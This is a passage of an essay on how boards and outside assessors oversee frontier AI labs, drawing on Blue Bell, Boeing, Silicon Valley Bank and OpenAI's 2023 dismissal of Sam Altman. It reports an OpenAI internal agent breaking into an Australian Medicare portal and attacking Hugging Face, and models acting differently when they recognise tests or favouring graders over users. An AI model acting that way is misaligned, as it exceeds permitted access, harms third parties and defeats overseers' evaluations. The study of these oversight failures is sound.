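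According to FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a university lecture on German company law, the ban on managers sitting on their company's supervisory board is meant to ensure that supervisors are impartial and act for the good of the company. The ban also covers managers' permanent deputies and, with some exceptions, employees with broad authority to sign for the company. Since 2009, a cooling-off period has prevented managers of listed companies from moving straight to the supervisory board, where they would review their own recent decisions.

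The law does allow a supervisory board member to fill a gap on the management board temporarily, but that member cannot act as a supervisor in the meantime. Bulgrin and Wolf, in the journal Die Aktiengesellschaft, note that companies have used this exception more often recently, and argue that lawyers have paid too little attention to the conflicts of interest it creates.

The CEO still supplies much of the supervisory board's information. The German Corporate Governance Code makes the management board responsible for reporting on strategy, risk and compliance, and says the two boards' chairs should talk regularly between meetings. But it also makes the supervisors responsible for ensuring that they get enough information. It recommends that they meet regularly without the managers, and that their audit committee also consult the outside auditors without the managers.

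At German companies with more than 2,000 staff, workers and unions hold half the seats on the supervisory board. According to FAU, on a board of 20, seven of the ten employee seats go to people who work at the company and three go to union representatives. At least one of the seven is a senior manager below the management board. Germany therefore excludes the CEO from the supervisory board but allows some other insiders. They could provide the second inside view that boards with only one insider lack. But they may know little about the matter in dispute, and they have their own interests, such as protecting jobs.

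This system has drawbacks. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger report that supervisory boards in the DAX, the index of Germany's 40 largest listed companies, average 15 members, compared with 10.7 on large US boards. Harris and Raviv's model predicts that each member of a larger group will do less of the reading. Separation also did not prevent the fraud at Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Managers were already excluded from the supervisory board, so lawmakers focused on the supervisors' expertise. In 2021 Germany made audit committees compulsory and required them to include experts in accounting and auditing.

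Lieder argued in *German Supervisory Board on Its Way to Professionalism* that German companies should be free to choose between one board and two. French companies have had this choice since 1966, and *Freedom of Choice Between Unitary and Two-Tier Boards* (Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues, 2014) studied how they use it. Companies tended to have a single board if outsiders found them hard to understand, and two if insiders had more opportunity to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. Chief executives were also more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance at companies with two boards, which suggests that those boards monitored them more closely.

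Belot and colleagues regard these results as broadly consistent with Adams and Ferreira's model and as an argument for letting companies choose between one board and two. But because the companies studied made that choice themselves, those with two boards may already have been readier to replace a failing CEO. The pattern also has conflicting implications for a frontier lab. Its work is very hard for outsiders to judge, which favours a single board that includes the CEO, but its leaders may have a great deal to gain from a release, which favours two boards.

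### Blue Bell and Boeing

Court cases about disasters give a closer view of what directors knew. In Delaware, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for hearing about the company's central risks, or if they deliberately ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such claims, but judges refused to dismiss two of them. At that stage, a judge assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true. Both cases then settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial, although many came from the companies' own board papers.

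In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its CEO, Paul Kruse, also chaired the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found that, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports about contamination in the years before the deaths. The board's minutes contained no sign that managers told the directors about these reports, though managers did pass on some favourable news about safety.

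Having Kruse on the board therefore did not give it the information it needed most. A board with a different chair could also have forgotten to ask about listeria, so this does not show that he was the cause. The court criticised the lack of any system for getting such information to the board, and directors can create one whether or not the CEO is a member.

The judges also had to decide whether enough directors were independent of Kruse to consider suing him. One director, W. J. Rankin, had spent his career at Blue Bell and become its finance chief. Kruse's family had helped raise money for a college building named after Rankin. A lower court had counted it as evidence of independence that Rankin voted differently from Kruse on a proposal to separate the jobs of CEO and chair. The Supreme Court disagreed, because deciding to sue someone is much harder than disagreeing with him about governance.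 Similarly, a director at an AI lab might argue with the CEO about a test but never vote to dismiss him.

Boeing's board looked much more independent. Dennis Muilenburg, the CEO and chair, was its only executive when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In its 2021 ruling in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found the allegations against the directors strong enough to proceed. No committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but, according to the complaint, did not address aircraft safety. The board did not regularly discuss safety or require regular reports on it, and managers gave the board only occasional, mostly favourable information.

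Employees also had no channel for taking safety concerns to the board, although Rule 10A-3 required Boeing's audit committee to provide one for complaints about accounting. After the first crash, the directors waited 25 days to hold their first conference call about it, and attendance was optional. In the court's account, the board accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not press for evidence.

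Boeing's case illustrates the danger Zorn and colleagues found in boards where the chief executive is the only insider. Twelve outside directors relied on one executive, who also set their agenda, to tell them about a problem that reflected badly on him. A better-informed outside director could have asked why the 737 MAX's flight-control software relied on a single sensor. But the allegations do not show whether the chief executive's role as chair, the lack of a second insider or the lack of a safety committee did the most damage, because Boeing had all three weaknesses.

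Boeing has since changed each of the formal arrangements that critics blamed. The board created a permanent aerospace safety committee in August 2019 and removed Muilenburg as chair that October. When the shareholders settled their case for $237.5 million, the company also agreed to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. This failure shows that a separate chair and a safety committee are not enough to make a factory safe, though it cannot prove that the changes were useless.

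### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Its board had a chair who was not the CEO and a separate committee of outside directors that oversaw risk, both of which Boeing's had lacked. Greg Becker, the CEO, sat on the board but not on that committee. The bank's failure suggests that keeping the CEO off the oversight body is not enough protection on its own.

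The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that the full board had not received adequate information from management about the bank's risks and had not held management accountable for them. Management's updates did not properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash until November 2022, four months before the collapse. Supervisors had also criticised the board's oversight in 2022, including its lack of experience with the risks of large banks. For about eight months of that year, the bank had no chief risk officer, so the committee lacked the person who is meant to inform it under Regulation YY.

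The review also describes how, when the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates would breach its risk limits, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, and the breach disappeared. A committee that saw only the revised result would have had little reason to worry. An AI lab could do something similar by changing how it scores a dangerous-capability test after a model exceeds the limit. This is a reason for overseers to hear from the people who ran the test as well as those who summarise it.

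Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee did not include the CEO, Becker, and did not get the information it needed. Supporters of a CEO's seat can cite this as evidence for their view, but Becker sat on the full board, which did not get the information either. Adding him to the risk committee would have given him another meeting with many of the same directors. A chief risk officer with direct access to the committee, and members able to question the model's assumptions, would have addressed the failures more directly.

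In all three of these notorious cases, managers knew something important that the board did not, even though the CEO attended the board's meetings. The cases help trace how information failed to reach the board, but they cannot establish which arrangement is safer. They leave out all the companies with similar boards that avoided disaster, and investigators who know the outcome can easily find warnings that directors should have noticed.

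### Rules that reach AI labs

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter commit to defining who is responsible for managing the most serious risks from their models. The chapter divides this work into four parts.

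Under the code, a company can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Ownership of the risks belongs to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as research and product development. At least one executive who does not run those activities must lead support and monitoring. For assurance, internal or outside reviewers tell the overseers whether the safeguards are adequate. The code also asks companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

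The code does not specify where the CEO may sit. It assigns oversight to the "management body in its supervisory function", a phrase that covers both a German supervisory board and a single board when it is checking management. A lab's CEO could sit on a single board and also lead the executives it checks. Regulators might object if the CEO joined the committee responsible for oversight, but the text does not forbid it. The clearest separation is below the board, between the executives who build the models and the one who monitors their risks. This resembles the bank rule, with its chief risk officer, more than the rule for audit committees.

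In the United States, the main new commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. That December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

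The terms Reuters described neither require the CEO to sit on a board or committee nor bar him from one. US labs remain largely free to decide this for themselves, apart from the conditions that state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring. The Accord could still change what overseers know, because an auditor who answers to directors could give them a second account of the lab's safety. An auditor whom the CEO hires and can replace would have a reason to avoid offending him. The SEC dealt with this problem in 2003 by giving the audit committee the power to choose the auditor, and the standards due in January could do the same for AI safety.

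## What the overseers of an AI lab need to know, and who can tell them

Like Boeing's directors, the overseers of a frontier AI lab may not know what its managers know. They also need some facts that nobody in the company knows yet. Giving the CEO a seat can help only with facts he learns before the overseers could learn them another way.

### What the safety tests leave out

A lab's own staff choose most of its safety tests, run them and write up the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined one such write-up, the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded, partly from an internal survey about use of the model, that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse,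 and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release. With only Anthropic's report to go on, it would probably have disagreed. The staff who ran the survey were the first who could have noticed its weaknesses. A CEO who read the finished report would have seen the same summary as a director, including the miscounted answer.

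A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, mentions its work with OpenAI on this in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two organisations found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do, and that as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over the user's instructions.

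Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all 200 tests, but recognised 150 of them as tests. Only the other 50 are good evidence of how it will behave with customers, and possibly nobody knows which 50. Safety researchers who read the model's written reasoning are likely to notice the problem first. Until they do, the CEO can wrongly tell the overseers, in good faith, that the model passed.

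### Use inside the lab, and the Medicare breach

Staff often use a powerful model long before the public can, and much formal oversight begins only after they have started. OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) authority over model launches, and the company's governance framework applies its risk process to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

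The best-documented case is a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

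An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of training and test runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident prompted this review. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The company has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

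For up to eight weeks, then, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known. Changing who sat on its boards could not have helped during that time, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI's security team then knew for four weeks before the Australian government did.

The dates reported so far don't show when Altman, the two boards or the SSC found out. If the committee heard in August and agreed to wait, it made an error of judgement. If it heard only when the government did, the company had failed to pass the information on, and the committee needed to hear directly from the security team. When a lab discloses an incident, it could settle such questions by giving the date its overseers learned of it.

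Slow reporting also happens outside AI companies. After OpenAI's email arrived, the Australian government took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

### Too little time and too few experts

A lab can decide on a release within days, while most boards meet every few months. Even METR, a specialist tester, complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Part-time directors who wait for the testers' results will usually have even less time.

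The CEO probably learns of a planned launch date first, long before the overseers need to act on it. But he can warn them by phone without sitting on the oversight body. A rule requiring that the overseers get the test results a fixed number of days before any launch would not depend on his remembering to call.

Expertise is harder to supply. When OpenAI made the SSC independent in 2024, a machine-learning professor chaired it, but its members also included a retired general, Paul Nakasone, and a former general counsel of Sony, Nicole Seligman. Those two could presumably judge a security plan or a legal risk better than the design of a test for deception. A CEO may be able to help with that, depending on their background. Dario Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran a company, whereas Altman's background is in start-ups and investing, so he would have to rely more on his staff.

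Outside experts are scarce too, and many of them know each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

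### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, which makes it harder even for a lab's researchers to know how fast its models are improving. METR studied this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

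METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. METR published that opinion on 5 November, almost four months later.

Amodei could not have given his overseers a certain answer in July, because none existed. They needed to hear that well-informed people could disagree. They are more likely to learn this from two researchers who hold different views than from one executive who has already chosen one of those views.

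### A briefing or a seat

The CEO learns about most of these matters from his staff. Safety staff tell him how the tests went, the security team tells him about an incident, and he passes on his version. Overseers who read the staff's reports themselves get the same facts without his summary. The CEO can still add his own judgement, such as which results worry him and what he plans to do about them. He can do this in a briefing and then leave, which is roughly how OpenAI's leadership deals with the SSC.

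OpenAI has operated both with and without its chief executive on its oversight committee. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee when it began. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee learned more with him or without him, because it does not publish its minutes and its powers changed when he left.

The main objection to relying on briefings is that a CEO who is summoned may volunteer less than one who is a member. Guests tend to answer the questions they are asked, but a member who hears the whole discussion can notice when the others have forgotten to ask something.

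A meeting in September 2026 shows how this might happen. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Altman met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, who later said that Altman had not mentioned the Medicare breach. Either Altman knew about the breach and did not bring it up, or he did not know and his security team would have been the better source. The meeting is weak evidence about boards, though, because Altman has a duty to report to his fellow directors and had no such duty to Marles.

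The cases of Blue Bell, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that a seat on the oversight body does not reliably make a CEO forthcoming either. A CEO who keeps quiet for fear of losing control, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, could be just as afraid of that as a member. Overseers can rely less on his goodwill by listing in advance the events he must report unprompted, with a deadline for each. The Medicare breach would have been an obvious event to include.

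The case for a seat is stronger when the overseers need to know about strategy. Only a few people at the top of a lab know which deals it is negotiating, or what the heads of rival labs have told them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed commitments for frontier labs on the pace of development, and promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever the others did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A director who wanted to know how far OpenAI would go to match Anthropic would have had to ask Altman, because a test report would not have contained the answer.

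Some of what the CEO knows should not affect a safety decision. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors of the commercial company to consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The directors would have good reason to ask Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, how close a less careful rival is to releasing a similar model, but they are not supposed to consider what a delay would cost shareholders. Overseers therefore need regular access to the CEO, but it is less clear why the CEO needs to be present when they deliberate.

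### Reports from the lab's own staff

Overseers can also hear directly from people who work for the CEO. In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would continue to receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on the results of monitoring after release. Such reports are more useful if their writers do not owe their positions to the CEO. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the framework OpenAI adopted after its leadership crisis of November 2023 had the CEO appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. Members who wanted to be reappointed therefore had a reason to avoid embarrassing the CEO.

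A lab could instead have its head of safety report to both the CEO and the safety committee, as US banks do with their chief risk officers, and require the committee's approval to dismiss her or cut her budget.

In 2023, Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote *How to design an AI ethics board*, argued for another channel, an internal audit team. The team would continually check how well a lab manages its risks and would report to the board independently of senior management. The auditors could check whether staff ran the safety tests that the lab's policy requires, and whether the summary given to the directors matches the results, without having to run the tests themselves. They might well have caught the miscounted survey answer. Schuett acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits and that audits would slow a lab down.

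Whistleblowing is for cases where the ordinary channels have failed. In April 2024 OpenAI opened an Integrity Line, where employees can raise concerns anonymously at any hour. The company's compliance, legal, security and employee relations teams handle reports of possible violations, and may share some with the board's audit committee. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed OpenAI's policy and found that concerns about AI safety now have their own category. Subject experts, senior leaders and potentially the SSC review these concerns. AIWI had worried about conflicts of interest in the legal team, so it also welcomed the compliance team's larger role.

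The words "may" and "potentially" are the weakness, because they let management's staff decide which reports the directors see. Senior leaders could also read a complaint about their own conduct before any director does. By contrast, the audit committee of a listed US company must itself set up the procedure for accounting complaints.

OpenAI's policy promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith, and expects managers to pass those concerns on promptly. Staff may not fully trust the promise, given OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers, which the next section covers. Employees can also only report what they have noticed. Even a perfect whistleblowing system would not have revealed the Medicare breach in July, when apparently nobody at OpenAI knew of it.

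### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a lab's systems. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions, aiming to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

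Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

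OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz quotes and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Lab and assessor | What the assessor examines | What it may publish |
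|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | The lab's risks, with employee-like access; six staff | Its findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reward; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms on confidentiality and delay |
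| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Redaction rights can matter a great deal. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's October assessment, the first large one under their closer relationship, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers which important evidence it could not discuss.

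Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older and apparently worse terms, which let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic still redacted nothing, but the three had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had much less confidential information to reveal. An assessor with closer access learns more, but the public sees a smaller share of what the assessor learns.

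One partial remedy is to have the assessor judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March, when it read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and assessed whether the stated reasons for each kind of redaction were good.

The redactions need not matter to overseers if they receive the full version. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the SSC will receive the complete findings, including those about internal models that Transluce cannot publish. Transluce can also take a dispute about access or redactions directly to the committee, much as an auditor can with an audit committee. The agreement is the clearest example so far of a lab giving an oversight body a source of information that does not depend on the CEO.

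METR has used a similar method across several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each lab that took part, and then a public one containing non-public details that the labs had approved. A lab's directors could ask to receive the private report at the same time as its managers.

A right to delay publication should be judged the same way. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible when a report would reveal a security flaw that attackers could use, but that risk is no reason to keep the finding from a committee that can halt the release.

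Other restrictions limit what the assessors can learn. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

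If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can prove it independently. An employee with doubts about a safety test would have good reason to stay quiet under these rules. METR had more freedom in dealing with employees at Anthropic a year earlier, when it drew on interviews with key employees to review one of the company's risk reports.

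OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

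The labs do have reason for caution, because an outside group that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in one and probed METR's systems for weaknesses in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The assessors also differ in how independent they are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a director seeking a second opinion on management would do better to ask one of the other three.

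Gyges has a more basic objection to embedded assessors. He argues that METR has too few people to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An assessor needs less authority if its job is to inform people who have it, such as directors who can dismiss the CEO. But if management can end the arrangement, the overseers could lose their source of information during a dispute, when they need it. Requiring the overseers' agreement to cancel the contract would reduce that risk.

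## OpenAI's disputes from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they had decided that they could no longer rely on what he told them. He returned within days. Much of what outsiders know about the episode comes from sworn testimony by former directors and executives in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and the company. OpenAI has since changed its board and legal structure, and Altman is no longer a member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but disputes over safety have continued.

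### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit oversaw the whole organisation. Three of its six members also ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed both him and Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned as president. TIME quotes the board as saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board."

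The outside directors had learned of some of the problems from other executives. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that, in Toner's testimony, one starting point was when Sutskever confided his concerns. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that the memo was 52 pages long.

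Zorn and colleagues expect this benefit from a second insider, but it came late at OpenAI. Although Sutskever had a vote on the board, he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in her first long interview about the dismissal, which Hetzner (2024) covered. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" and had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*.

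According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley similarly testified that the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

The most specific allegation about safety came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. According to Peters, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had excused a new AI model from review by the internal deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

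If Murati's account is right, the check worked because she knew whom to ask. An outside director who heard the same statement from Altman would probably have had no reason to call Kwon. But the allegation concerns what Altman told another executive, so it is only indirect evidence of what he told the board.

Altman rejects these descriptions. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that miscommunication and a breakdown in trust led to his dismissal, and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. He also said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped aside from transactions where appropriate. Murati called her criticism of him "completely management related" and opposed his dismissal.

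### What the review and the trial settled

After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal for a special committee of the new board. It interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," in the words of OpenAI's summary. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances (9to5Mac, 2024).

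The reviewers' conclusion is closer to Toner's account than it may seem. She testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A director who thinks the CEO has misdescribed the company's safety processes can no longer judge whether its products are safe, even if she has no complaint about any particular product. The reviewers' conclusion should be taken seriously because they read documents that outsiders have not seen, but with some caution because they worked for directors who gained control of the board through the old board's defeat.

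The trial did not settle the matter. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. His complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so even a ruling on the merits might not have decided whether Altman misled his directors.

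David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave evidence on what a nonprofit's board should do in such a case. According to Piedmont Exedra, he considers it unacceptable for a CEO not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers paid him, and he assumed their allegations were true.

### What Altman's seat changed

Altman's seat made it harder to dismiss him. If the decision required a majority of all six directors, it needed four votes, and Sutskever's was the fourth. On a board of five without Altman, three votes would have been enough, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have acted without an executive's vote. They would still have needed Sutskever's evidence, but he might have given it sooner if he had not also had to vote against his boss.

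The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* cites a New York Times report that Altman had tried to remove Toner in the weeks before his dismissal. She had published a paper that he reportedly saw as critical of OpenAI, and he reprimanded her for it, according to an email the newspaper obtained. If someone loyal to Altman had taken her seat, his opponents would have had only three of the six votes, one short of a majority.

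Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors as part of this effort, but he denies being dishonest. A CEO can have legitimate reasons to object when a director publicly criticises the company, and other directors may agree with him. According to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he supported removing Toner but did not give a reason. He had also wanted D'Angelo to leave the board or take less part in it after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. The chatbot gave D'Angelo a real conflict of interest, but his departure would have left the board with one fewer independent director.

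Altman's position on the board also affected how the others prepared. Toner said they were sure that he would do everything in his power to undermine them if he suspected anything, so they acted without his knowledge. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

Regular executive sessions and their own lawyer might have let the outside directors investigate for longer without alerting Altman. Taking away his board seat would have helped less with secrecy, because Brockman would still have chaired the board. Any serious inquiry also had to question executives who worked for Altman, and one of them could have told him.

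### Four days without a seat

Between his dismissal and his return, Altman had no vote on the board and no right to attend its meetings, but he still got most of its members replaced.

Neither of the people the directors chose to replace Altman fully supported his removal. The directors first made Murati interim CEO, but according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she championed the effort to bring Altman and Brockman back. After two days, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

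Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, which gave OpenAI's employees an alternative employer. Employees protested, and McCauley testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup." Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

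Sutskever then changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. In court, he also confirmed the criticism of Altman he had written in the memo. His reversal is therefore evidence of how much pressure the directors faced, but weak evidence of whether they had been right about Altman.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. He testified that one of his main conditions had been replacing the old board with a stable one that "would work with me." Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed. A CEO can fairly want directors he can work with, especially after such a crisis, but the board he was supposed to answer to had to accept his terms on who would oversee him. That gave him more influence than a place on a nominating committee would have.

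Altman returned as CEO without a board seat and did not regain one until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). For more than three months, OpenAI's chief executive was therefore not on its board, as is the case at many New Zealand companies. The period is too short and too unusual to compare with what came before or after.

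In 2023 the law professor Roberto Tallarita drew attention to boards that lack a counterweight to the CEO. OpenAI's board was an extreme case. The directors of an ordinary listed company can seek support from large shareholders when they dismiss a CEO. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and investors in its commercial arm pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors had a legal duty to the mission, but nobody with money or staff at stake would defend them when they acted on it.

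### A safety committee with Altman and then without him

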